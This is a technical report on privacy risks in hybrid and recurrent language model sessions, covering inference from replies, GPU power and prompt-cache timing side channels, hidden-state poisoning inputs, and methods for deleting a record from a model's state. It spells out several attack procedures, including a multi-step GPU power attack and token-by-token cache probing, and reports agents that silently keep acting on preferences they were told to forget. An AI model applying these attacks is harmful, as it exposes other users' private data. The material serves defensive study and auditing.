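An ordinary chat user sees the text of their own session, without probabilities or stored states. They can recover earlier material most easily by asking for it. In Afendulev and colleagues' main tests, hybrids with both memories intact returned the requested item at least 96% of the time. If the woman leaves her session open on a shared computer, someone else could ask what she first wrote about. Hiding the message on the screen would not prevent this if the service still resumes from the old KV cache.

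Users can also learn something about hidden instructions from the language and tone of the replies and the rules they follow. With enough replies and a suitable inversion model, users may be able to reconstruct the general meaning of a system prompt. They are much less likely to recover its exact wording, or an account number that the replies never mention.

If the service shows probabilities, a user can also test a suspected value by checking the probability the model assigns to it. This matters most after an operator has tried to delete a record. None of these output attacks gives a user access to another customer's session. That would require a stolen state, a hardware leak or a fault that mixes sessions.

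None of these studies tested whether a reader could infer a medical condition from a hybrid model's replies to unrelated questions many turns later, so the question raised by the low-salt recipe remains open. An auditor could run a set of otherwise identical sessions, state a condition in half of them, ask the same harmless questions in all of them, and train a classifier to identify from the replies which sessions mentioned the condition.

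## Leakage through power use and response times

To continue a session, a server has to process the session's stored state, which takes electricity and time. If the amount of either depends on what the state contains, someone might learn about the lithium message without obtaining the state or seeing a reply. Fu and colleagues demonstrated such a leak through power use in two laboratory experiments. Attacks that measure response times don't require access to the hardware. Researchers have detected the shared caches that these attacks exploit on commercial services, but the published tests use attention models.

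### Why power and time depend on private data

A chip stores numbers as bits and uses a little energy whenever a bit changes. Replacing 00000000 with 00000001 flips one bit, while replacing it with 11111111 flips eight. A chip can therefore run the same steps for two users and still draw slightly different amounts of power, because the numbers differ. Attackers have long used such differences to recover encryption keys.

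Private data can also change which parts of a model run. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The recurrent state influences the vector that the router receives, so the same public word can go to different experts in two sessions. When a server processes several sessions together, it groups their tokens by expert. Each additional expert in use adds work and makes the computation take longer, which can show in power readings and response times.

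### A chip with a fixed schedule

In their first experiment, Fu and colleagues used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, on a board made for power measurements. The chip carried out the part of a Gated DeltaNet read that uses the old state. For each output number, it calculated

c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c₁₂₈s₁₂₈

Here the s values come from the stored state and are rounded to eight bits, and the weights c come from the current token's query, key and gates. The chip did these multiplications in the same order for everyone, so the order itself leaked no information.

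The researchers trained classifiers on power traces for invented people whose private facts they knew, then tested the classifiers on traces for 64 other invented people. In the control, the chip used the same weights and schedule but multiplied public numbers instead of the private state. The classifiers correctly identified the condition of 51 people when the chip used the private state and 11 in the control. Guessing would get about 16 right.

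This control was not completely clean. The weights came from each person's private session, and the private state could still reach one of the chip's input registers. This may be why the control score for the vault word was 25, well above chance. Fu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the same weights for everyone and no private numbers in the control:

| Correct out of 64 | Own weights: real state | Own weights: control | Same weights: real state | Same weights: control |
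|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 51 | 11 | 51 | 18 |
| Vault word | 49 | 25 | 42 | 15 |
| Both | 40 | 5 | 34 | 5 |

The second test is better evidence that the state itself leaks, since nothing else differed between people. The scores for the real state use the difference between each person's real and control traces, but an attacker would probably have no control traces. Using only the real traces, the classifiers still identified the condition for 47 people in the first test and 49 in the second.

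The attacker needs physical access to the device and many repetitions. The first test took 1.6 million recordings over 89 minutes, including the controls. The chip also read the same unchanging state repeatedly, whereas a working model changes its state with every token. Fu and colleagues did not try this method on a GPU, where thousands of operations run at once and their signals would mix.

### A GPU shared between tenants

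NVIDIA's multi-instance feature divides one GPU into partitions with separate memory and computing units, but the card's power reading covers all of them. On the A100 GPU that Fu and colleagues used, a user without administrator rights could get this reading, and so could a program in a container with access to only one small partition.

The model was Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a hybrid with 40 mixture-of-experts layers that uses six experts per token in each. The attack estimates a person's age by comparing their session with four public sessions, called anchors:

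1. The server processes the target session together with 15 copies of an anchor. All 16 receive the same eight public tokens.
2. The server repeats the work with a 16th copy of the anchor in place of the target.
3. The attacker reads the card's power every 20 milliseconds and finds the moment when it drops because the work has ended.
4. The difference between the two end times shows how many extra experts the target session used. The attacker repeats the measurement with the other three anchors and estimates the age from the four results.

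The 16 identical sessions use the same experts, so the server runs 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 groups of expert work. A target adds one group for each expert it uses that the anchor does not. If the anchor uses experts 1 to 6 and the target uses 1 to 4, 7 and 8, the server runs two extra groups for that token and layer. In a check on 32 sessions, the targets added between 209 and 465 groups, or 11% to 24%. Repeating the work many times increased the average difference in end times to about 1.1 seconds.

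Fu and colleagues ran the attack in two forms on the same 60 invented authors. In the isolated run, only the recurrent state came from an author's text, and all authors had the same public KV cache and convolution state. In the service test, each session kept everything the model had computed from the author's text, and one ordinary account sent the requests and read the power use.

| Average error in years | Isolated recurrent state | Full service test |
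|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the exact expert choices | 7.56 | 8.32 |
| Estimate from power readings | 7.78 | 9.64 |
| Estimate from the anchor-only readings | 11.35 | 11.02 |
| Guessing the median age | 11.33 | 11.33 |

The service test cannot show whether the information about age leaks from the recurrent state, because the KV cache and convolution state also influence the router. The isolated run rules out those other sources by keeping everything except the recurrent state identical. No real service would combine session data this way, so the service test is a better guide to the practical risk. In that test, the advantage over guessing was only 1.7 years, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

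In the isolated run, measuring each person took 320 seconds, with two 40-second slots for each of the four anchors. The attacker also had to calibrate the method on 24 other people in the same session, which took more than two hours. Access is a larger obstacle than time, because the attacker's account in the service test had permission to add text to the victims' sessions, though not to read them or the model's replies. The isolated run kept other jobs out of the victim's partition, and neither run showed how well the attack works while other jobs keep the GPU busy. The attacker predicted only age in both runs, so whether GPU power can reveal a diagnosis remains untested.

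### Response times on shared caches

If several customers share a prefix cache, one of them can send guessed text and infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same text. This works regardless of what the stored numbers contain.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then prompts with the same first 95% from another, and compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers and cache sharing between unrelated accounts at seven. After they reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

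The audit did not produce a practical way to extract unknown prompts. One additional cached token saved too little time to detect reliably. Repeating a measurement was also difficult, because the attacker's first guess enters the cache and makes the next reply fast regardless of what the victim sent.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used the order of replies, which doesn't require precise timing. The version of SGLang they attacked served waiting requests with the longest cached openings first. Their attack, PromptPeek, sends likely next tokens among filler requests and checks which guess moves ahead in the queue. It then adds that token to the known text and repeats.

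On the researchers' own server running Llama 2 13B, the PromptPeek attack recovered all or part of 95% of prompts without prior knowledge, and 81% of the text on average. It needed about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses per prompt, depending on the type of prompt. An attacker who knew the template needed far fewer requests. For one fitness prompt, 60 were enough to recover the user's gender, age, weight and height. Answers to a standard form asking for a diagnosis and current medication could be exposed in the same way. The attack recovered much less text once more than 200 simulated users shared the server, because new requests pushed the older entries out of the cache.

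Heavy traffic can also hide the difference in response times between cached and uncached prompts. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this effect on a live vLLM server. The AUC for distinguishing the two kinds of prompt by response time, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, fell from 0.650 under the server's normal traffic to 0.531 with moderate added load.

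An operator should not rely on other traffic to hide a cache hit, because a hit also shortens the wait for every request queued behind it. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) surrounded each guess with their own small requests and counted how many processing steps these took to finish. On one vLLM server at up to half its capacity, a single guess detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) of at least 0.98.

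Large services may be harder to attack this way. In a second paper, *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) sent long and short prompts to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs. They tried to distinguish the long prompts from the short ones by timing the responses to other requests sent just before and after. On all three APIs, any difference was within measurement noise.

Separate caches for each account prevent hits between accounts only if the provider can tell its customers apart. *CacheProbe* (2026) found no sharing between accounts when testers called OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly. When testers used OpenRouter, which relays requests to many providers, it found hits between accounts at all three. Every request that tested for sharing between accounts hit the cache at Groq, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. *KeyPooling* (2026) explains that a relay can remove the separation by sending different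 customers' requests under shared credentials.

### What sparse checkpoints change

No timing attack on a hybrid model appears to have been published, so the risks have to be inferred from how the caches work. *HiState* (2026), a design for managing hybrid caches, points out that a hybrid session can resume only from a saved checkpoint, even if the KV cache covers more of the text. Matching a few more tokens therefore saves no time unless the match reaches another checkpoint.

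By default, vLLM spaces recurrent checkpoints 528 tokens apart for Qwen3.5-9B, so an attacker could not use response times to extend a guess one token at a time. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) proposed sharing caches only in units of several tokens as a defence against such guessing, and sparse checkpoints have a similar effect by accident. Spacing can be wider in other models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that one recurrent checkpoint in the model tested takes at least as much memory as about 4,000 tokens of KV entries.

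Short messages may leave nothing to detect. Liu and colleagues cite a bug report that prefix caching had no effect on Qwen3.5 prompts shorter than 528 tokens. If the lithium message opened a session on such a server, an attacker would have to wait until the conversation passed the first checkpoint, then guess all the text before that checkpoint, including the model's reply.

A long form with one unknown field is more exposed. An attacker who knows the other 527 tokens can try each likely drug name in turn. Only the right name produces a hit, and that hit skips 528 tokens of work, which should make it easier to detect than a hit that skips a single token.

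Some newer caches remove part of this accidental protection. FrontierReplay can save checkpoints at 16-token boundaries, according to Wang and Wang, so an attacker would have much less text to guess at once. SGLang's checkpoints at branch points could create another signal if an attacker sends the same guess twice with different endings. If another customer had sent the same opening, the attacker's first request could cause the server to save a checkpoint where that request diverges from the customer's text, which would speed up the second request. An auditor can test for this with two accounts and made-up text.

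### Risks and remedies

For cloud tenants, shared caches are a more realistic risk than the GPU power attack, because an attacker may need only an account and a good guess. Tenants should ask whether their provider separates caches by account and whether any relay between them and the provider combines customers' credentials. The power attack matters mainly if other customers can both read the GPU's power use and add text to a tenant's sessions.

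GPU operators should let only administrators read a whole device's power use. An operator can check this by requesting a reading from inside a tenant's container, which should fail. Fu and colleagues report that NVIDIA recommended disabling telemetry on partitioned GPUs after an earlier attack, Energon, used the telemetry to identify the type and settings of other users' models. Linux also restricted access to a processor's power readings after the PLATYPUS attack used them to recover encryption keys.

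Fu and colleagues tested no countermeasure, so nobody has measured how much restricting telemetry reduces leakage from a recurrent state. Restricting telemetry would remove the only signal their GPU attacker used. Just slowing the readings to one per second might not be enough, because the average time difference was also about one second and the attacker can repeat the measurement.

Hiding the power readings may also not be enough, because the attack used them only to find out when the work ended, and a service that notifies the client at that moment reveals much the same thing. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao found that expert choices in an attention model affected response times enough to expose cache hits that their system was meant to hide, with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. When they corrected for the experts involved, the advantage fell to at most 0.034. Operators should therefore also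 prevent one account from continuing another's session.

When customers share a cache, an operator can delay each reply sped up by a cache hit until it would have been ready without the hit. In tests on attention models, Isonomy reduced the advantage this way from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07, while keeping up to 98% of the throughput. The delay does not hide a request's effect on others in the queue, so an operator should first check whether customers can detect one another's load. The commercial results may not apply to a small server.

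Chip designers cannot protect a state with a fixed schedule if power use still depends on the numbers being processed. This matters most for devices that an attacker can hold and measure, such as a phone or an office computer. In a locked data centre, chip-level attacks are a lower priority than telemetry that tenants can read remotely.

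## Why a session does not forget by itself or when told to

Private facts do not reliably disappear from a stored state without a special deletion procedure. Later text, new facts meant to replace the old ones, or a request from the woman to forget that she takes lithium can weaken or hide a fact without removing it.

### How fast old text fades

A recurrent state changes only when the model processes a token. A checkpoint saved on Monday holds the same numbers on Friday, so abandoning a session erases nothing from it.

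If the session continues, older text does lose influence. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, measured influence as the change in a layer's output at token t when the input at an earlier token s changes slightly. For layers whose gates multiply each channel by a number between 0 and 1, they proved that

|∂yₜ/∂xₛ| ≤ C · e^(−κ(t − s))

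C is a constant, and κ is proportional to log(1/a), where a is the largest gate value in any channel. Influence therefore falls at least exponentially with distance. But the channel that decays most slowly sets the rate, so a single gate that stays close to 1 can preserve an early write for thousands of tokens.

The theorem covers Mamba and many kinds of linear attention. It does not cover Gated DeltaNet, because that model also moves content between channels, but a similar limit applies. Mia and Amini (2026) show in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* that Gated DeltaNet's overwriting step can only reduce what the gates have left of an old value.

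Wang and colleagues then hid a false statement in long documents and asked two models to retrieve it. Mamba-Codestral-7B, which has no attention, did worse when the statement came near the beginning, while the attention model Mistral-7B did about equally well at every position. In a separate test, Mamba classified images by reading 1,024 pixels in sequence. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut its accuracy by 81%, while noise in the first 32 cut it by 2%.

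These tests measure how much early text affects the output, but a state can contain more than the output shows. A write that has shrunk to 1% of its original size is still in the stored numbers, although later writes may obscure it. Fu and colleagues' probe still identified some private conditions after 24 public turns.

Developers also have a reason to slow the fading, which harms recall. Wang and colleagues fixed the gate of one channel at 1, so that nothing written there decays. This raised the recall of a two-layer Mamba model from 36.0% to 56.4% in a test with 256 pairs of items. A model built this way would carry a trace of the lithium message in that channel for the whole session.

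### Models that never learn to forget

Even without a fixed channel, training can produce gates that barely decay the state. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, examined eight heads in one layer of Mamba-2 and calculated how much of the first token's write survived. In three of the heads, more than 99.7% remained after 8,000 tokens. If later text produced similar gates, half would remain after 1.8 million tokens. This is consistent with the theorem, since exponential decay can be extremely slow.

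Chen and colleagues attribute this to the length of the training texts. The released Mamba-2 models trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and their states could hold what mattered from a whole text. Discarding old material would not have improved their predictions, so they did not learn to do it.

Two experiments support this explanation. In one, researchers trained a model with 370 million parameters on texts of 512 tokens and periodically tested whether it could recall a five-digit number hidden in filler text. As training went on, its recall improved on texts of up to 512 tokens but worsened on longer ones, where old material it had not discarded interfered.

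In the other experiment, they varied the state size and the length of the training texts. Models learned to forget only when the texts exceeded a certain length, which grew in proportion to the state:

T ≈ 5.17N − 4.47

Here T is the required length in thousands of tokens, and N is the size of the state in millions of numbers. For the Mamba-2 model with 780 million parameters, whose state holds 19.3 million numbers, this gives about 95,000 tokens.

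A model that has learned to forget can still keep an early detail. After further training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved the five-digit number almost perfectly from contexts of 256,000 tokens. The repetitive filler gave the model little else to store, so a real conversation would be a harder test. Still, an operator cannot assume that a short code is gone just because a lot of text has followed it.

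These thresholds may not apply to current Qwen and Kimi models. Chen and colleagues excluded Gated DeltaNet because it can overwrite information as well as let it decay, and newer models may have trained on much longer texts.

### Speeding up the decay

If slow gates preserve private text, an operator could try to make them faster. Mia and Amini did this in November 2026 with three Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, although their aim was to shorten the models' reasoning. In these models, a gate has the value

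α = e^(−λδ)

The rate λ is fixed for each head after training, while the step δ depends on the current token. Doubling every λ squares every gate and, if δ is constant, halves the time a write takes to decay by half. In the smallest model, this changed only 288 numbers.

With doubled rates, the models wrote 12.2% to 22.6% less reasoning on a set of 200 maths problems. Mia and Amini detected no loss of accuracy on this set or on four others. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 76.0%, mainly because more of its answers finished within the limit of 34,000 tokens. Among finished answers, however, accuracy fell in eight of nine comparisons, possibly because the faster-forgetting models also finished harder problems. The researchers did detect losses at 2.25 and 3 times the original rates.

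The study measured the length and accuracy of mathematical reasoning, not privacy, but its formula suggests that doubling the decay rates would do little in the heads that retain the most, where the risk is greatest. If the gates had left 10% of a write, doubled rates would leave 1%. If they had left 99.7%, as in the slow Mamba-2 heads, doubled rates would leave 99.4%. The change also removes nothing from the KV cache and doesn't affect a checkpoint until the model resumes from it. An operator who wants faster decay for privacy would have to repeat the probe tests on the altered model.

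Some AI agents also apply decay to a separate store of written memories, giving older records less weight. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that this does not satisfy a deletion request, because the right query can still retrieve the record.

### Why lost recall is not erasure

Under the delta rule, new text can also overwrite an earlier value directly if it produces a similar key. If the woman writes that she has switched to another drug, the state may lose some of what it held about lithium. But she can't choose which keys the model computes, and questions about train times may never produce a similar one.

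Overwriting can be much stronger in an attack. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies short inputs that make a model lose information about earlier text. Such an input can push the gates towards zero for several tokens, which shrinks the old state, and then add a large update to the state.

Each model read the summary of a research paper, followed by one of seven attack inputs and six unrelated summaries, and then answered true-or-false questions about the first summary. Without an attack, Mamba-2.8B answered 61.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Five of the seven inputs lowered its score by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, or roughly 40% to 70% of its lead over guessing.

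Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, answered almost perfectly despite all seven inputs, perhaps because its attention layers could still look up the text. But one specially optimised input reduced its accuracy to chance. The same input also made an attention-only model fail, so recurrence may not have caused the drop.

Overwriting of this kind would make a poor deletion tool because it can affect anything that came earlier, including a service's safety rules. Similar inputs also made Jamba more likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker, raising the success score from 0.49 to 0.74. The wording made little difference, since Mamba lost 7.5 points after an input about deleting earlier material and 5.4 after a matching one about keeping it. The damage therefore does not come mainly from the model following a request to forget.

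Information may also remain in the state after the model stops recalling it. Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token inputs after which the state of Mamba's first layer pointed in almost the same direction whether or not other text had come before, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means the same direction). The remaining difference, about 8% of the state's length, could still carry information. Most inputs optimised for this effect also harmed recall less than ordinary-language inputs did, so the model could evidently still use information from elsewhere. The researchers did not test whether a probe could read the lost facts from the state.

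A model can fail to recall information because its state keeps too much. Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens often failed to retrieve a five-digit number from texts longer than 16,000 tokens, even when the number had appeared recently. Chen and colleagues then slightly reduced how much the models' state retained and how much they wrote to it, without retraining them. The models predicted long texts better after this change because old material had been interfering with new. An auditor who saw only the failed answers might have wrongly concluded that the model had forgotten everything.

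Some new designs keep exact copies of what the recurrent state would lose. Cui (2026), in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, describes HOLA, a design that adds a small cache to each Gated DeltaNet layer. The cache keeps the keys and values of the 64 tokens that changed the state most, however long ago they occurred. The score for each token is

m = β‖e‖

where e is the difference between the new value and what the state already predicts, and β is the write gate. If the state returns 4 for a key, the new value is 10 and the gate is 0.5, the score is 3. A token stays in the cache until 64 others have higher scores.

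In a model with 340 million parameters, HOLA retrieved a hidden item from 32,000 tokens of text 58% of the time. The rate was 14% without the cache and 24% when the cache kept the most recent tokens instead. Cui did not test private data, but an account number or an access code is hard to predict, so its tokens may score highly and stay in the cache. An operator of such a design should treat the cache like a KV cache, since it holds separate entries for individual tokens.

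### Why an instruction to forget is not enough

If the woman writes "forget that I take lithium", the model processes her request as more text. Its attention layers keep the old entries in the KV cache and add new ones, including entries for "lithium". Its recurrent layers update the state as usual, with no step that finds and removes the earlier message. The model may stop mentioning lithium, but only because the new instruction influences its replies.

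Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested how well models ignore outdated values. They gave each model a stream of updates for 46 categories and asked for the latest value in each. Each category received between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number, and many wrong answers were earlier values from the same category.

Telling the models to forget the earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates and made one model worse. Errors clustered around the instruction, and models often gave values from just before it. A staged exchange that made the earlier updates look like a finished task worked better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45, but accuracy still declined as more updates followed.

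Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, so newer models may do better. They measured mistakes under heavy interference and did not test attempts to extract a secret. But their results show that the old version of a fact can still influence a model's answer after the fact has been corrected or the model has been told to disregard it.

A more direct test for privacy is whether someone can still get a value the model was told to forget. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, using agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, an attention model. When a later task called for a personal fact, the agents revealed it in 86% of sessions without an instruction to forget and in 38% with one. But when the researchers tried six different questions on each of 90 sessions, at least one question recovered the value in every session. Asking what the model had been told to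 forget worked in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of task.

A fact an agent was told to forget can also affect its choices without the agent mentioning it. In another test by Yao and colleagues, an agent had to pick one of two similar providers after learning that the user wanted to avoid one of them. The user then withdrew that preference, and the researchers told the agent to forget it. The agent still avoided that provider every time, compared with 32% of the time when it had never seen the preference, and it never mentioned the reason. An assistant told to forget the lithium might keep steering the woman away from ibuprofen.

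Instructions to forget have also failed on Kimi Linear, a hybrid model with a recurrent state. After Ramesh told it to forget the target value, the model still returned it in 33 of 40 sessions.

### Three meanings of "forgotten"

Someone who says a system has forgotten a fact may mean any of three things, and Ramesh found that one can be true while another is false. The strictest meaning is defined by the never-stored state, the state the model would hold if the session had never included the record.

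| Claim | How to check it | What can still remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not say it | Ask for the fact in several ways | Effects on the agent's choices, and traces that a probe can read |
| An attacker cannot detect it | Run named attacks, and compare the results with sessions that never contained the record | Anything that a different attack would find |
| The state is as if the record had never been there | Compare all the stored numbers with the never-stored state | Other copies of the session, and later messages that repeat the fact |

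The last claim is the strongest for any one copy. If the recurrent state, the convolution state and the KV cache all match the never-stored state, nobody can learn more from that copy than from the remaining text. A mismatch doesn't prove that the fact can be recovered, since the difference might be too small or irregular for any attack to use. The first two claims depend on the questions and attacks tried, so an operator making either claim should list them.

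## Deleting one record from a state

Suppose the woman asks the service to delete her message about lithium and keep the rest of the session. The operator has four options, which Ramesh compared on the same sessions:

1. **Instruct.** The operator adds a message that tells the model to forget the record.
2. **Mask.** The operator stops the attention layers from reading the record's KV entries and leaves the recurrent state as it is.
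3. **Subtract.** The operator saves the change that the record made to the recurrent state when it arrived, and later subtracts that change from the current state.
4. **Replay.** The operator returns to a checkpoint from before the record and processes the surviving text again.

The never-stored state is the standard for judging all four. The model computes it by reading the same session without the record. The later text stays the same word for word, including the assistant's replies, even where the record influenced them.

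Replay meets this standard by design. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves that a run rebuilt only from the remaining inputs can depend on the deleted content only through information about it in those inputs. An operator can therefore reuse a checkpoint saved before the model processed the record, but generally not a state or KV entry computed afterward.

### When subtraction works

Subtraction would be attractive if it let the operator avoid processing thousands of tokens again. To find out when it gives the right state, Ramesh compared two runs over the same later text, one with the record (+) and one without it (−). Each follows the general update rule:

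S⁺ₜ = S⁺ₜ₋₁A⁺ₜ + b⁺ₜ

S⁻ₜ = S⁻ₜ₋₁A⁻ₜ + b⁻ₜ

Here t counts the tokens after the record. Let Δₜ = S⁺ₜ − S⁻ₜ be the difference between the two states. Subtracting one line from the other, then adding and subtracting S⁻ₜ₋₁A⁺ₜ, gives

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁A⁺ₜ + Fₜ

Fₜ = S⁻ₜ₋₁(A⁺ₜ − A⁻ₜ) + (b⁺ₜ − b⁻ₜ)

The term Δₜ₋₁A⁺ₜ is the earlier difference after one more update. Fₜ is a new difference, which arises because the record changed how the model processed token t. After two later tokens, the total is

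Δ₂ = Δ₀A⁺₁A⁺₂ + F₁A⁺₂ + F₂

The operator can save Δ₀, the state just after the record minus the state just before it, and carry it through the later updates to get Δ₀A⁺₁A⁺₂. Subtracting this from the current state gives a result that still differs from the never-stored state by F₁A⁺₂ + F₂. For any number of later tokens, subtraction reaches the never-stored state only if the accumulated F terms cancel.

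Ramesh illustrates this with single numbers. Just after the record, the state is 2 with the record and 1 without it, so the saved difference is 1. The next update keeps all of the old state in both runs, but adds 1 in the run with the record and 0 in the other. The final states are 3 and 1. Subtracting the saved difference from 3 leaves 2, which is 1 more than the final state without the record.

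An operator can't check in advance whether the F terms will cancel, because calculating them requires running the session without the record, which is the work subtraction was supposed to avoid.

Even if every F term is zero, the operator has to carry the saved difference forward correctly, and how to do so depends on the update rule:

| Update | What the operator needs | Effect of different later text on the record's contribution |
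|---|---|---|
| Additive | The saved difference, unchanged | None beyond rounding |
| Decay | The total decay of each channel since the record | Up to 10.9% |
| Delta rule with decay | Every later update, applied in order | 12% to 49% |

Since an additive layer never removes a write, the saved difference stays valid. With decay, the operator multiplies each channel of the difference by the share that has survived. This scaling isn't enough for the delta rule, which also moves content between channels. In the two-channel example from the start of the report, one delta update turned (1, 0) into (3/8, −1/8). Decay alone would have produced (1/2, 0), and scaling each channel separately can't turn the zero into −1/8.

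Ramesh confirmed this arithmetic on Kimi Linear. When the later keys, values and gates were held fixed, the carried difference matched the record's effect to within 0.001%. With the model's real inputs, subtraction never produced the state the model would have had without the record, in any of 36 comparisons. The two states differed by a median of 15.0% of the state's size before subtraction and 12.6% after.

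### How the imprint changes over a long session

Ramesh also measured the record's imprint, which is the size of the difference between the two states as a share of the never-stored state. Across 24 synthetic set-ups, the median imprint was 30.8% just after the record and 4.5% after another 4,096 tokens. In some layers it was still as high as 24.2%.

At that point, subtracting the fully carried difference left 4.4%, hardly better than doing nothing. Allowing only for decay left 6.0%. Subtracting the original difference unchanged left 27.5%, much worse than doing nothing, because most of what it described was no longer in the state.

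Replaying part of the later text didn't make the method work. When Ramesh processed the first half of that text again and used subtraction for the rest, the remaining difference was still 56% of its original size.

### The test on 40 sessions

These measurements compare states, but an attacker may see only the model's output. Ramesh therefore tested whether someone could still recover or detect a deleted value from that output. The test used Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers. Each of 40 sessions contained one invented administrative record to delete, such as a shipping entry with a distinctive code. Each session also had three records to keep and either 128 or 1,024 tokens of neutral text after the deleted record.

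Ramesh first asked for the code directly, then ran a candidate-scoring attack, in which the attacker already suspects a particular code and has access to the model's probabilities. The attacker measures the probability the model assigns to that code under each of three fixed prompts and averages the log probabilities. A high score suggests that the record was in the session.

Ramesh set the threshold using 40 other sessions that had never contained their target record, aiming for a false alarm rate of 5%. In the test, the attack wrongly flagged 3 of 40 such sessions, or 7.5%.

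| Method | Sessions that returned the code | AUC of the attack | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 40 | 1.000 | 40 |
| Instruction to forget | 33 | 1.000 | 40 |
| Subtraction | 40 | 1.000 | 40 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.740 | 12 |
| Masking and subtraction | 0 | 0.519 | 3 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.500 | 3 |

Compared with a neutral instruction of the same length, the instruction to forget made each token of the code only about 13% less likely on average. Subtraction alone failed because the attention layers could still read the record. This fits the earlier finding that hybrid models retrieve exact items mainly from the KV cache.

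Masking stopped the model from returning the code, but each token of the code was still about 1.6 times as likely as in the model that had never stored it. The masked model might be acceptable for a service that shows only text. In a separate test, Ramesh sampled 2,400 replies from masked models after 4,096 more tokens, and only one contained the secret.

Adding subtraction to masking brought the attack close to chance (AUC 0.519), even though subtraction alone left about 70% of the difference in the recurrent state. Someone who stole the state could train a probe on what remained. Ramesh did not test this, so the AUC applies only to an attacker who sees probabilities.

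Replay matched the never-stored state exactly in all 40 sessions and in the 40 used for calibration. The comparison covered the recurrent state, the convolution state, the KV cache, the position counters and the scores for every possible next token. All methods preserved the answers about the records meant to stay.

Replay matched the reference exactly partly because Ramesh processed the text in identical pieces for both. A busy server that groups requests differently could round some numbers differently. An auditor who finds a tiny mismatch should run the never-stored session twice and check whether the two runs differ by as much.

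The attack results come from one model, 40 synthetic sessions and three fixed prompts. With so few sessions, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 19.9%. An attacker who adapted the prompts to earlier answers might detect more. An attacker without a suspected value would have a harder task, but this does little to protect a diagnosis or a common drug, because there are few plausible values to try.

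### Results on other models

The same pattern appeared in four other models with recurrent layers. Ramesh tested 32 records on Qwen3.5-4B, each with a short and a long stretch of later text. In all 64 cases, replay matched the state in which the record had never been stored. In the three layers examined, subtraction left an average of 52% of the record's effect after the short text and 58% after the long one.

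Ramesh wrote down predictions for Mamba-2, Falcon-H1 and RWKV-7, based on their update rules, before running the tests. As predicted, tracking each channel's decay was enough to carry the saved difference forward in Mamba-2 and Falcon-H1, but not in RWKV-7, which uses a form of the delta rule. In all three models, the record also changed later updates, so replay recovered the state the model would have had if the record had never been stored, but subtraction did not.

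Subtraction can also overshoot. In Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, it made the deleted value about 21% and 26% less likely per token, respectively, than if the record had never been stored. An attacker who knows what probability to expect in a session that never stored the record could treat an unusually low one as a sign of deletion.

Low numerical precision does not explain the failures. Ramesh ran eight of the sessions on Kimi Linear's original 16-bit weights and on an 8-bit version of them. Subtraction left 65% to 82% of the difference at 16 bits and 67% to 78% at 8 bits. In both cases, what remained was more than 20,000 times the measured rounding error.

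### What replay costs

Replay time depends on how much text follows the record. Ramesh timed it on a Mac Studio with a session of 128 records. Deleting the newest record left no text to process again. Deleting the oldest took 6.70 seconds, almost as long as the 6.77 seconds needed to rebuild the whole session. The lithium message opened its session, so deleting it would be close to this worst case.

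Frequent checkpoints shorten the wait but take up storage. In Kimi Linear, a checkpoint of the recurrent and convolution states takes 41.4 MiB. The table shows what Ramesh found for the 128-record session, with estimated times for the three sparser schedules:

| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Average replay time |
|---|---|---|
| One at every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 seconds |
| One in 16 | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 seconds |
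| One in 32 | 0.20 GiB | 4.31 seconds |
| Only the oldest | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 seconds |

Keeping one checkpoint in 16 saves 93% of the storage and adds only about 0.4 seconds. A hybrid also needs the KV entries for the text before the record, which these figures don't include. The operator must also have the surviving text, which may already be gone if the retention period is short.

Subtraction was slower and took more storage. To carry a saved difference forward, Ramesh's software logged 481 KiB of data for every later token, so the log outgrew a full checkpoint after about 88 tokens. Carrying the difference took 9.4 milliseconds per token, while processing the text again took 1.32. Updating the difference as each token arrives would avoid the log, but the operator would have to keep a separate running difference for every record that someone might ask to delete.

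Replay can also correct a record. In one example, Ramesh replaced a statement about breast cancer with one about a benign breast lump, then processed the later text again. In all 12 such tests, the model gave only the new answer. Replay also worked when Ramesh deleted one record, added a new one and deleted another.

### Memories that make deletion easier

Some researchers have tried to avoid replay by changing how a model stores its context.

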